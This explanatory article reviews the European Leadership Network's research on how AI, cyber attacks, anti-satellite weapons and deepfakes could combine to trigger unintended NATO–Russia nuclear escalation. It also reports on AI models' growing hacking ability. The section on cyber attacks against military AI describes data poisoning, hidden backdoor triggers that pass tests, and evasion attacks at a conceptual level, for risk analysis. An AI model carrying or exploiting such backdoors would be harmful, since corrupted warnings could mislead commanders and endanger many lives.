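# How AI, cyber operations and other new military technologies could combine to cause nuclear escalation: the European Leadership Network's analysis and its proposals for NATO and Russia

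## What is the European Leadership Network, and what does it fear could happen?

The European Leadership Network (ELN) is a London-based network of former, serving and rising European leaders, with a small research staff. Since 2020 its researchers have studied how new military technologies affect decisions about nuclear weapons when several are used at once. They call these emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs), meaning new or newly important technologies that could change military affairs, such as AI, cyber tools and anti-satellite weapons. They worry less about a planned nuclear attack than about a war in which a government uses nuclear weapons even though it never meant the conflict to go that far.

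In a hypothetical example, NATO and Russian troops exchange fire on the border of a Baltic state. To slow Russian reinforcements, a NATO cyber unit breaks into a military network near the front, unaware that the network also carries data from Russia's missile-warning satellites. A few hours later, one of those satellites goes silent. It may have failed, debris may have hit it, or someone may have blinded it with a laser. Officers in Moscow cannot tell which, but by now they have found the intrusion. Then a radar picks up objects that the analysis software classes as probable incoming missiles. Officers would normally use the silent satellite to confirm or dismiss such a warning. The Russian president has perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to launch before any missiles arrive. The same sequence could occur with the two sides reversed.

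This is an illustration, not a forecast, though specialists take its middle step seriously. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describe a similar case in which a state uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyber attack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. The European Leadership Network warns on the project's current web page, *Nuclear and New Technologies*, of a "chain reaction of unintended consequences" that could end in nuclear use. At the project's first workshop, in January 2021, some participants judged misinterpretation or miscalculation to be the greatest risk of nuclear use, ahead of a strategic nuclear attack. Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey (2021), who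 reported the discussion in *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity*, thought such a mistake more likely to grow out of a conventional conflict than to happen without warning. The organisers had built the workshop on a worst-case scenario, so these views describe what could go wrong and don't estimate how likely it is.

### The organisation, its members and its funders

The European Leadership Network (ELN) was founded in 2011. It says it was inspired by Barack Obama's 2009 call in Prague for nuclear disarmament, and that its work soon widened to unintended war, new military technologies and the absence of dialogue and arms control. It now has more than 450 members from politics, the armed forces, diplomacy, business and civil society. An older ELN page listed 38 former foreign ministers and 27 former defence ministers among them. Lord Browne, a former British defence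 secretary, chairs the network. Robert Ondrejcsák, a former Slovak ambassador in London, became executive director in March 2025, after Sir Adam Thomson, a former British ambassador to NATO, retired. The ELN also runs two networks for younger specialists, one of which aims specifically to bridge the divide between Russia and the West.

That aim has become harder to pursue. On 26 March 2025 the ELN suspended the membership of Russian citizens living in Russia, because the Russian authorities had declared its activities there "undesirable", according to its *Senior Network* page. Under Russian law, people who take part in the work of an organisation with that label can be prosecuted. Months earlier, the ELN had brought Russian experts together online to discuss how states might review their own nuclear safeguards. The ELN still writes proposals for NATO and Russia, but Russian specialists living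 in Russia can no longer help shape them as members.

The original version of the project page, also titled European Leadership Network's *Nuclear and New Technologies*, lists two German funders of the work on new technologies, the Federal Foreign Office and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, and three American ones: the Carnegie Corporation of New York, the MacArthur Foundation and the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Federal Foreign Office also co-organised a workshop in 2021, hosted another in 2024 and supports the current phase, according to the ELN's impact report, Kersley (2025), *The power of diverse networks*. Because Germany is a NATO member, the project's main government funder is also part of the audience for its recommendations to NATO.

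Kersley puts the government share of the ELN's funding at 55%, but the ELN's entry in the register of the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, suggests about 30%. It shows income of £1,267,560 for the year to February 2025, including £386,096 from three government grants. The two sources may class some grants differently. The ELN is small, with 15 employees, and closely tied to the people who write for it. Sir Graham Stacey, a retired Royal Air Force officer who held senior NATO posts and co-wrote several of the project's papers, became a trustee in February 2026.

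ELN publications carry a notice that the institution "holds no formal policy positions" and that the opinions are the authors' own. Recommendations to NATO therefore come from particular authors rather than the ELN, and other members of the network may disagree with them. The German government does not adopt the authors' views either. Workshop reports need more care when cited because they summarise remarks without naming the speakers, and Kubiak and colleagues add that their text does not reflect the view of any individual participant. When a report attributes a judgement to "some participants", readers cannot tell who held it, so it would be a mistake to give it the authority of the former NATO commanders who attended.

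### What nuclear command, control and communications do

The ELN's authors are concerned above all with nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3: the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. The work falls into five tasks:

- Detect: satellites and radars register a launch or an explosion.
- Assess: analysts and their software work out whether the signal is real, what it is and where it is heading.
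- Consult: military commanders and ministers confer with the leader who holds the authority to use nuclear weapons.
- Decide: that leader orders a nuclear response, some other response, or none.
- Transmit: an authenticated order reaches the crews of submarines, missiles or aircraft, or word reaches them to stand down.

These tasks must all fit within the same limited time. When a warning concerns incoming missiles, their flight time sets the limit, and every minute that analysts spend on a doubtful signal leaves one less for consultation and decision. Decision time, the interval between a warning and the last moment leaders can act on it, therefore shrinks when the information is poor as well as when the missiles are fast. In the Baltic illustration, the silent satellite first impairs detection, which then leaves the president less time to decide.

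National systems differ. Bianco and Paul (2024), in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, point to Britain, which keeps its whole deterrent on submarines and needs to get an authenticated firing message from the national authority to the boats. The United States has to connect its president to several kinds of nuclear force through a network that can survive attack. Hundreds or thousands of people may work in such a system. Bianco and Paul consider communications the greatest vulnerability in a nuclear posture and think military planners tend to underrate it. A state with unreliable communications cannot be sure of retaliating, and it may be unable to tell its forces or its opponent that an alarm was false.

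### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Chernavskikh and Palayer define nuclear escalation as a conventional conflict intensifying or widening past a threshold that at least one party considers critical, and ending in the use of nuclear weapons. One party may not know where the other's threshold is. Like most writers on the subject, they classify escalation by what the escalating state intended.

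Escalation is deliberate when a state wants it. A government losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's offensive or frighten the enemy into ending the war.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state's deliberate act has an effect it did not foresee, usually because the act crossed one of its rival's thresholds. For instance, an air force might bomb a radar to protect its own aircraft. If the other side also relies on that radar to warn of nuclear attack, it could conclude that a strike on its nuclear forces has begun.

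Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act. For example, an early-warning system reports missiles that do not exist, and a leader who believes the report orders a launch.

A single crisis can involve more than one kind of escalation. In the Baltic example, NATO chose the cyber intrusion but did not foresee how Moscow would interpret it, so that step is inadvertent. If the president then launches on a false radar warning, the final step is accidental. The ELN writes mostly about such unintended routes, but new technologies can also affect deliberate choices. Bianco and Paul note that a state that fears losing its NC3 in a crisis may feel compelled to strike first while it still can.

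### The technologies

Bianco and Paul consider six technologies. Artificial intelligence covers software that recognises patterns, makes predictions or recommends actions, and armed forces can use it to sift sensor data, check warnings or advise commanders. Autonomous weapons and drones can navigate, search and in some cases strike without a human operator, alone or in swarms. Offensive cyber capabilities let an attacker enter computer networks to spy, shut systems down or alter data that others rely on. Counter-space capabilities jam, blind or destroy satellites, including those that provide missile warning and military communications. Deepfakes are AI-generated images, recordings or texts that people can barely tell from genuine ones, such as a forged presidential speech or order to a commander. Quantum technologies use the physics of very small particles for computing, sensing or communication,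 and might one day break the encryption that protects military messages or help to track submarines.

Of the six technologies, quantum computing is the least related to the illustration above. Bianco and Paul's boldest claim is that quantum computers could run 100 trillion times faster than conventional supercomputers. Such a figure can hold only for particular calculations, because quantum computers are not faster in general.

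The ELN and its partners chose the six technologies by reviewing patents and other literature for novelty, growth and possible disruptive uses in war. Hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, are not among them, although an earlier strand of the project had included them. Bianco and Paul explain that some ballistic missiles already fly at hypersonic speeds and that experts dispute what the newer designs add. They look five to ten years ahead from 2024, so some of the interactions they describe are informed assumptions about the early 2030s. They also accept that political, military and psychological factors may matter more than technology in some crises.

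### The project since 2020

The main publications and meetings, in order, are these:

- 2020: the ELN and its partners begin the project. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, surveys 75 English-language sources for it.
- January to March 2021: a pilot workshop with former senior decision-makers, and the report on it by Kubiak and colleagues.
- March to June 2021: a workshop with the German Federal Foreign Office, and the report on it, Mishra, Kubiak and Stacey (2021), *New technologies, complexity, nuclear decision making and arms control*.
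- February 2022: two reports, one of them the Heinrich Boell Foundation's *Emerging & disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons decision making* (2022).
- November 2023: public presentation of a study of AI and strategic stability that the US State Department sponsored, at the event Arms Control Association's *The Risks That AI Poses for Nuclear Decision-Making* (2023).
- July 2024: Bianco and Paul's Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework, a list of risks with matching safeguards and questions for governments.
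- February 2025: a statement by the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG), an informal group of former officials and experts that the ELN convenes with partner bodies. Andreasen and Browne (2025), in *Reversing the slide to nuclear war*, count 64 signatories from 21 countries.
- April 2025: a policy brief on digital twins, computer models that imitate a real system, by Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025), *Using digital twins to navigate uncertainty in nuclear weapons decision-making*.
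- February 2026: a report by Ganna Pogrebna and Rishi Paul on human bias in nuclear decisions.
- June and July 2026: commentaries by Oliver Meier, on AI companies, and Nikita Gryazin, on the Rome Declaration, both on the programme page European Leadership Network's *Nuclear Weapons and Emerging Technologies*.

### NATO and Russia at the end of 2026

The proposals in these papers face worse political conditions than the project's founders did in 2020. Russia's war against Ukraine continues, and on 1 December 2026 NATO (2026) said it was strengthening its defences against a Russian "campaign of hostile actions". New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to its central limits while the two sides worked on a successor, and by December no negotiations had begun, as Daryl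 Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and their declaration did not mention Ukraine, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The dialogue, if it happens, would leave out NATO as an alliance and its other two nuclear powers, Britain and France. NATO itself appears to have little contact with Moscow. In June its secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the alliance was taking no part in the Council of the EU's attempts to contact Russia, as Babych (2026) reported in *НАТО дистанціювалося від спроб Ради ЄС зв'язатися з Кремлем*. Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko told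 the state news agency RIA Novosti in October that Russia and NATO have an emergency channel and use it when they need to, according to Ramazanov (2026), in *В МИД рассказали о канале экстренной связи между Россией и НАТО*.

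## Why would several technologies together be more dangerous than each alone?

The ELN's case for studying these technologies together dates back to its pilot workshop report of March 2021, in which Kubiak and colleagues argue that technologies acting in combination create "a distinct problem" beyond the effects of each one separately. They accept that it is hard to predict how many technologies will affect a leader in a future crisis, or in which combinations. Their reasons for worrying are therefore general, and most concern what a leader can find out and believe in a few minutes.

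### The argument of the 2021 workshop report

Kubiak and colleagues expect new technologies to make war even more confusing by producing more information than leaders can take in before they must act. The same technologies can also give leaders a false impression of clarity. This may be more dangerous, because a leader who knows that information is missing has a reason to wait.

Leaders would also have trouble deciding which machines to trust. When machines exchange data with each other, it may become impossible to understand fully how a particular warning came about. A country attacked by drones would have to work out whether the enemy ordered the attack or a faulty algorithm caused it. It may know nothing about the biases in its opponent's software, even though it can study those in its own.

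Faked media would make leaders doubt statements from people as well as information from machines. Kubiak and colleagues imagine ten versions of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, making contradictory statements while the other side tries to work out which one is real and whom to answer. They think leaders today would face far greater uncertainty than Khrushchev and President Kennedy did, because more technologies now affect nuclear decisions and it is still unclear how they would interact with nuclear weapons in a crisis.

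The comparison makes 1962 look clearer than it was. Kennedy received two messages from the real Khrushchev within about a day, on different terms, and his advisers argued over which to answer. They also did not know that Soviet forces had already brought nuclear warheads for short-range weapons to Cuba. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, used to say that the world had simply "lucked out", as Sauer (2024) recalls in *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*. Deepfakes would still add uncertainty beyond Kennedy's choice between two real offers, because a leader facing ten convincing fakes could not be sure that the opponent had made any offer at all. But satellites now give leaders better data and more time to follow a crisis, a benefit that Trinkunas and Lin (2026) set against the dangers in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable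 on strategic stability. The workshop report gives no measure showing that uncertainty has grown overall.

Kubiak and colleagues also expect more parties to interfere. Few states could affect a nuclear crisis in 1962, but some of the new technologies are cheap enough that non-nuclear states, and possibly criminal groups that want to cause chaos, could use them to disrupt a confrontation between two nuclear powers. The companies that develop the technologies also become involved. Some participants thought non-strategic nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind intended for a regional war, would be especially hard to shield from this interference. Kubiak and colleagues also question whether governments can adopt the technologies and still keep people in charge of the hardest decisions, and suggest that such control could be an illusion.

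The workshop's worst-case scenario combines these worries in one sequence of events. An unknown group causes a satellite collision whose knock-on effects destroy much of the world's space capability. Armed forces launch untried drones to replace the lost sensors and communications. The drones and other unfamiliar sources send back so much information that commanders need AI to sort it. Malware then corrupts the AI, and the drones lose their links and act on their own. When the leaders finally try to talk, several convincing copies of each opponent appear.

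In this scenario, several failures together are more dangerous because each one makes people depend on a substitute they have practised with less, and the next failure hits that substitute. But every step has to happen, and each added step makes the whole sequence less likely, even if it makes the story more vivid.

### Why a different effect need not be a worse one

Later ELN reports state the central claim in two ways that are easy to confuse. Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky wrote in *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (2022) that a combination of technologies could have different effects from those of the individual technologies, citing the political scientist Robert Jervis for the idea. Bianco and Paul wrote in 2024 that the combined effects "exceed the sum of their individual parts".

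The claim in the 2024 report is much stronger than the one in the 2022 report. According to the 2022 report, the risk from two technologies together, if it could be measured, need not equal the sum of the risks each adds by itself. It could be higher or lower, or of a kind that neither produces alone. According to the 2024 report, the combined risk is higher than the sum.

Several technologies together can sometimes be less dangerous than their separate risks suggest. AI can help an attacker write malware, but it can also help a defender's network detect and repair an intrusion, so a state that faces AI-written malware and has AI defences may be about as safe as before. An elaborate system can also lose its effect when one component is missing. Durkalec and colleagues point out that AI tools for advising commanders may be useless without reliable surveillance data. Even the 2021 workshop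 report acknowledges that technologies, "including in aggregate", could help leaders avoid miscalculation.

Durkalec and colleagues report that military planners expect the greatest impact from using several technologies together. The planners mean impact on military tasks, which is different from the risk of nuclear escalation. An army that fights better with combined technologies may well frighten its opponent more, but showing that requires a separate argument.

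The research available when the project began could not settle this question. Brad Roberts of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory reviewed it for the ELN in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability* (2021). He found that most studies dealt with one technology and "only rarely" with interactions. Many authors seemed to assume, rather than conclude, that disruptive technologies are dangerous. Predictions for many of the effects also conflicted. Some writers expected warfare with these technologies to make a first strike more attractive, because attackers would find their targets more easily. Others expected it to make a first strike less attractive, because forces would survive better or because neither side could escape retaliation.

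Bianco and Paul assume in their framework that the technologies' combined effects exceed the sum of their separate effects, but they present no measurements to support this. One of the 15 risks they list, difficulty with attribution, does involve a combination. An attacker who uses cyber tools, AI and deepfakes together makes it harder to tell a real threat from a staged one. Other risks on the list, such as malfunction and lack of training, could arise from a single technology.

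Still, the combined danger can be greater than the sum of the separate dangers, for example when leaders have little time to decide. Suppose they have ten minutes, and the same few officials must check a satellite that has stopped transmitting, a suspicious video and a possible network intrusion. If each check takes four minutes, the officials can complete any two but not all three.

### How a shared weakness changes the odds

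Shared dependencies are another such circumstance. A small calculation, using invented figures rather than ELN estimates, shows how much they can matter.

Suppose a state has three safeguards against a false missile warning: a satellite, a radar and a direct line to the opponent. Each fails 1% of the times officers need it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

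If all three depend on one communications network, and a fault in that network disables them all on 0.1% of occasions, the chance of joint failure rises roughly a thousandfold, from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

An inspector who tested the safeguards one at a time would hardly notice the change, because the failure rate of each would rise only from 1% to about 1.1%. This is the best argument for the ELN's approach, because a government that commissions separate studies of its satellites, radars and hotline could receive three reassuring reports and miss the combined danger.

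The example also shows what the danger depends on:

| Arrangement | Chance that every safeguard fails together |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three safeguards that share a weakness | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same weakness | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The same three, plus a fourth that is fully separate | about 1 in 100,000 |

Adding another safeguard that relies on the same network barely reduces the chance of joint failure, while adding one that doesn't makes joint failure a hundred times rarer. If engineers give each of the original three safeguards its own network, the odds return to one in a million. The number of technologies is therefore a poor guide to the risk. A state could safely use a dozen new systems if they had nothing important in common. Even a state with no new technology could be at risk if its old systems shared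 a power supply.

The same applies to Bianco and Paul's proposal that several AI systems check one another's sources and reasoning. This would help if the systems differed in their design and training data. If they were copies of one model, or had learned from the same flawed records, they could all make the same mistake and appear to confirm it.

However, diverse safeguards would also give officers conflicting reports more often. If three independent safeguards each have a 1% chance of failing on a given occasion, the chance that at least one fails is about 3%. Officers would need time to sort out the conflicts. Durkalec and colleagues expect a similar problem where intelligence agencies, the armed forces and a leader's own staff all use different algorithms, and they warn that contradictory findings could lead to confusion or paralysis.

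Separate systems also offer less protection against a determined enemy than against accidents. The calculation treats failures as chance events, but an attacker can choose to hit the satellite, the radar and the hotline at the same moment. Separation forces the attacker to succeed three times, because no single point of failure would disable all three, although it does not make the three attacks independent.

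### Andrew Futter's objection

In the same month as the workshop report, Andrew Futter, a professor of international politics at the University of Leicester, published a more sceptical account, *Explaining the Nuclear Challenges Posed by Emerging and Disruptive Technology* (2021). After examining hypersonic weapons, missile defence, AI, anti-satellite weapons and cyber operations, he concluded that some challenges are "more marginal, established and manageable" than others have suggested, and that politics matters more than technology.

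Hypersonic missiles are an example of what he means by marginal. Some ordinary ballistic missiles already fly as fast, and some of their warheads can manoeuvre too. The newer glide vehicles slow down as they approach their targets, which may make them easier for certain defences to hit. Anti-satellite missiles can reach low orbits in minutes, but they need several hours to reach the high orbits used for detecting missile launches, so the victim would have considerable warning. Jamming, lasers and hacking are harder to dismiss, and Futter describes such non-kinetic attacks on satellites as a major concern.

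Much of the rest is not new. Engineers built one of the first computers for nuclear air defence in the 1950s, and both superpowers partly automated their warning systems during the Cold War. Futter adds that most AI in nuclear systems follows fixed "if-then" rules, because operators can predict what it will do. He wrote this before general-purpose AI models came into wide use, so this part of his case most needs rechecking.

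He calls the risks manageable partly because nuclear-armed states seemed reluctant to hand the most critical decisions to machines. He names one exception, Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed torpedo with some autonomy. He also thinks governments still have time to agree on restraints if they have the political will.

Futter's argument about politics is clearest on missile defence. He writes that Russia will probably dislike American and NATO defences in Europe whatever the equipment can do, because it fears what they might become. He therefore gives dialogue and shared norms as much weight as formal treaties or limits on particular technologies. Some of the literature that Roberts reviewed supports him, including Michael Horowitz's judgement that countries go to war for political reasons and that accidental wars have been "more myth than reality".

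Futter also complains that writers in this field lump threats together and reason from worst cases. He is criticizing the wider debate, but his criticism fits the 2021 workshop well. *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability*, a commentary on the European Leadership Network's own site, also objects both to treating the technologies as one "monolithic" risk and to generalizing from a single case to all of them.

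Futter nevertheless advises analysts against studying the technologies in isolation. He writes that they are interwoven and maturing at the same time, which makes their "cumulative and combined effects" more significant than any single development. His work fed into the project's first literature survey, which the laboratory developed with him and the ELN, according to Roberts's *Multi-Domain Complexity and Strategic Stability in Peacetime, Crisis, and War* (2021). In an article a year later, summarised in The Third Nuclear Age's *Andrew Futter publishes article on 'Disruptive technology and nuclear risks' in Survival* (2022), he still saw hype in the debate but judged that nuclear risk was changing, in many cases for the worse.

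### What is left of the disagreement

The ELN's authors accept much of what Futter says about politics. Bianco and Paul concede only that other factors may dominate in some cases. Durkalec and colleagues go further and conclude that cultural, political and military considerations are "likely to have a more decisive role" than the technologies. They think leaders rarely decide on technological grounds alone, and that fear, humiliation or a desire for revenge could influence their calculations.

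The ELN's concern remains even if this is true, because politics and technology affect different parts of the risk. The chance of nuclear use by mistake is roughly the chance of a serious crisis multiplied by the chance that the safeguards fail during it. Politics largely determines how often NATO and Russia enter a crisis in which a president has to interpret an ambiguous warning. Technology has more influence on whether the warning is wrong and whether anyone can find out in time, though politics matters there too, since a leader who already expects an attack is more likely to believe a false alarm. Even if politics accounts for most of the danger, a hidden weakness shared by several safeguards could multiply the rest.

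The war in Ukraine is evidence against the more alarming versions of the argument. The two sides have used cyber operations, satellite intelligence, drones and hypersonic missiles in the same conflict, and Trinkunas and Lin find that these battlefield uses have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation. But they think it is too early to draw a firm lesson, and the contributors to their roundtable are pessimistic about the short to medium term. The ELN worries most about cases in which NATO and Russian forces fight each other directly, which has not happened in Ukraine.

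Futter and the ELN analysis therefore differ mainly over how large the added risk is and how urgently governments should act on it. They agree on method, and the calculation above supports them. Futter has the stronger case on the size of the risk for now, because nobody has shown that combined effects generally exceed the sum of their parts. Whether they do in a given country depends on details that governments keep secret, such as whether its satellite and radar data pass through the same software before they reach the president.

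## How could a cyber attack on an AI system lead to a nuclear crisis?

If satellite and radar data pass through the same software, an enemy who corrupts that software can distort both at once. In *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (2024), Alice Saltini, a specialist in AI and nuclear weapons who used to work at the ELN, traced how such an attack on military AI might lead to a nuclear crisis. Nuclear-armed states hesitate to give AI critical functions in NC3, but Saltini also worries about AI outside it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are adopting AI for conventional purposes, and some of those systems can influence nuclear decisions.

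### How attackers can interfere with military AI

Saltini sorts attacks by whether they compromise the integrity of a system's results, the confidentiality of what it has learned, or its availability to the people who need it.

Attacks on integrity, which she calls the most common, make a system produce wrong answers. Image-recognition software usually learns from large numbers of labelled examples, and an attacker who can alter those examples can teach it false associations, a technique called data poisoning. A poisoned targeting system might overlook enemy vehicles or classify friendly troops as hostile. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that an attacker can also plant a hidden trigger, so that the error occurs only when a particular pattern appears (Kunertova, 2026). A system with such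 a trigger could pass ordinary tests and still fail in battle.

Attackers can also alter the data that an AI system receives after it has been trained, a method known as evasion. Saltini gives the example of drone imagery modified so that the software no longer recognises a mobile missile launcher. The attacker may not need to enter a network, because optical illusions and false signals can mislead a sensor from outside.

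Attacks on confidentiality reveal how a system works or what data it was trained on. Some military models are trained on classified material, so an attacker might infer what that material contained by studying a model's answers. Saltini adds that someone who understands a model well is likely to find further ways to deceive it. For instance, a spy who learns which camouflage patterns defeat a surveillance model would know how to hide a missile launcher from it.

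Attacks on availability stop a system from working when people need it. An attacker might flood it with requests or encrypt its files and demand a ransom. If the system manages supplies, troops could run short of ammunition or fuel at a critical moment. Saltini acknowledges that this threat is not unique to AI.

Kunertova expects attackers to try all of this because attacking a model often takes less skill and money than building one. Changes that make a model harder to fool also often make it perform worse, and fixing one weakness may worsen another. She therefore thinks poorer states and even non-state groups could compromise military operations. That seems too broad, because an attacker first has to find the right military model or the data it learns from, and she notes that this requires intelligence gathered in advance. States with large spy agencies have a considerable advantage in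 gathering it.

### From a corrupted system to a nuclear decision

Saltini describes several ways in which such an attack could raise the risk of nuclear use. The most direct goes through intelligence. An attacker corrupts an AI system that interprets surveillance data, the false results reach NC3, and leaders perceive an imminent threat that does not exist or misunderstand what their rival is doing. For this to end in nuclear use, five things must be true:

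- Results from the AI system reach the people who assess nuclear threats.
- The attacker can alter the system's training data or the data it receives.
- The error makes the rival look more dangerous, and nobody discovers it in testing.
- Other sensors and analysts do not contradict the error in time.
- Leaders believe the false picture and decide that it calls for a nuclear response.

The first condition is plausible, though outsiders cannot check it because governments keep the details of NC3 secret. Saltini (2025) warns in a later policy brief, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, that manipulated data could reach NC3 from intelligence platforms outside it. The second condition is also plausible, at least for a capable state.

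The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. Most attackers would want to hide their own forces, as in the example of the disguised launcher, which makes those forces look less dangerous. Few governments would want a nuclear-armed rival to see missiles that are not there. A false alarm is more likely to come from a clumsy attack with unforeseen effects, or from a third party that wants a crisis. Discovering the attack could also cause alarm, because officers who learn that their software has been missing launchers for a month may reasonably wonder what else it has missed and assume the worst.

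The fourth condition is the least likely to be met. Officers who receive an alarming report from a corrupted system can usually check it against other sources, though they could not in the Baltic illustration. A state can lose this protection, however, if it installs AI in the software that merges those sources. Saltini's 2025 brief treats redundancy, a second way of doing the same job, as a requirement for safe use. By her standard, an AI failure should never be able to cause a catastrophe.

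A second danger is that deception tempts a government to strike first. Saltini does not say which government. The attacker might strike because it thinks its rival can no longer see an attack coming, or the victim might strike because it fears it will soon lose that ability. Either would have to believe that the deception works and that striking first is better than waiting. The second belief is harder to justify, because the other side could retaliate with any weapons that survive, such as those on submarines at sea. The attacker would also have trouble confirming that the deception had worked, since, according to Kunertova, the effects of cyber attacks on military AI can be difficult to assess in real time. That uncertainty ought to discourage governments from relying on such attacks when deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

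Saltini's last route begins with a conventional defeat. A cyber attacker exploits a highly networked force, and one failure causes another until the force can no longer fight effectively. In an extreme case, she writes, its government might consider a limited nuclear strike as a last resort to restore deterrence. Such a strike would be deliberate escalation, although the attacker may not have intended it.

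This route requires a force that depends so heavily on its network that a fault can spread through it, and that has no practised way of fighting without the network. It also requires a war, under way or imminent, in which the state could not accept defeat. The final step is the least plausible, because the leader must believe that limited nuclear use would stop the enemy without bringing a larger nuclear reply. However, the route does not require anyone to mistake a false warning for a true one, so better sensors would not help. A force that can revert to radios, paper and manual control might never reach the point of defeat.

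### Fakes, uncertain culprits and misplaced trust

The harm a false picture causes depends partly on the people who receive it. Bianco and Paul include several human weaknesses among the risks in their 2024 framework. Faked media could disrupt talks between leaders and also the chain of command. An officer who knows that software can imitate a commander's voice may hesitate when the real commander calls. Bianco and Paul mention tools that score how trustworthy a recording is, and expect a contest between machines that produce fakes and machines that detect them. If so, officers will still need another way to contact the supposed speaker.

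Attribution also becomes harder, because it requires establishing whether there was an attack at all and, if so, who carried it out. Kunertova expects that complex military AI will sometimes fail on its own, and that officers will have trouble telling such failures from foreign interference. A state that did interfere could also call the result an accident. The opposite mistake is just as likely in the Baltic illustration. Having found NATO's intrusion in one network, Moscow may blame NATO for a satellite failure that NATO did not cause.

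Bianco and Paul also describe how people can trust software too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without examining it properly. In a nuclear crisis, an officer might pass on a false missile warning because the software assigns it high confidence. Officers may also distrust software whose reasoning they cannot follow, and reject a correct warning. If the software correctly classes an object as a harmless research rocket but a suspicious leader refuses to believe it, this distrust leads towards escalation.

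Officers cannot safely believe every alarm from a warning system or dismiss every one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system examines 10,000 suspicious signals over many years, and one of them comes from a real attack. If the system detects 99% of real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless signals, it will probably flag the attack, but it will also produce about 100 false alarms. Any single alarm therefore has only about a 1% chance of being real. Officers who believe every alarm will nearly always be wrong, but if they dismiss every alarm, they will miss the real attack.

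If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also raises the alarm, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 50%, and a third raises it to about 99%. But if an attacker has corrupted software that all three sensors share, three alarms are no stronger evidence than one.

Independent sensors help with both automation bias and undue distrust, but most other remedies help with only one. To counter automation bias, a commander has to slow people down before they accept the system's assessment. Officers could write down their own judgement before seeing it, or face planted false alarms in exercises. To counter distrust, a commander has to give people good reasons to rely on a system that deserves it, such as its record in realistic tests and the evidence behind a particular alert. Training that teaches only suspicion will reduce automation bias but may well lead officers to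 reject more correct warnings.

Making the software easier to understand might reduce distrust, but Saltini wrote in early 2025 that no technique could make large AI models interpretable without some loss of performance. After a known cyber attack, distrust is justified, so training staff to trust the system would not solve the problem. They would need engineers to establish which outputs they can still use.

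These errors also limit what a "human in the loop" can achieve. In 2024 the US Congress affirmed that carrying out a president's nuclear decision must require positive human action. A person who approves whatever the machine recommends would meet that requirement but add little protection. The partners in a joint American and European project, described in the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, consider the principle necessary but not sufficient to prevent every kind of accident involving AI.

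Bianco and Paul also fear that people who rely on AI for years will lose the ability to work without it. This makes attacks that leave the AI unavailable more dangerous. Saltini wants forces to be able to return to manual control when something goes wrong, but this would help little if crews had not practised it for years.

### AI-assisted hacking since 2025

Saltini mentioned in 2024 that North Korea had already used AI to support cyber attacks. AI has since become much better at this. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis by the American think tank IAPS, models already had sophisticated cyber abilities throughout 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was a notable improvement in February 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model yet for cyber operations, and gave access only to a few large technology companies.

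*Autonomous Cyber Operations and Europe's Governance Gap*, by Csernatoni and Pawlak, reports on tests of the AI model Mythos Preview by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model had a 73% success rate on expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden data. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company network. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* reports that the model succeeded in six of ten attempts at this intrusion, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and in three of ten attempts on a simulated industrial plant.

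The speed of improvement may matter more than these scores. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Capability would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. According to ActuIA, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend.

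Csernatoni and Pawlak note that Mythos Preview had much more difficulty with a hardened network under active defence. Nuclear command networks should resemble that network more than the simulated company. But the test took place in April, and at the institute's estimated rate of progress, its results are weak evidence of what AI models will be able to do in December. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

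An attacker can also begin with a less well-defended network. The routes to a nuclear crisis that Saltini describes start in conventional forces and intelligence agencies, which also depend on suppliers and public infrastructure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* notes that much critical infrastructure runs on antiquated software. Nuclear forces are also more exposed than they once were. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* describes how they moved from floppy disks and analogue processors to networked intelligence and digital control, which gave states new capabilities but also gave their enemies new targets.

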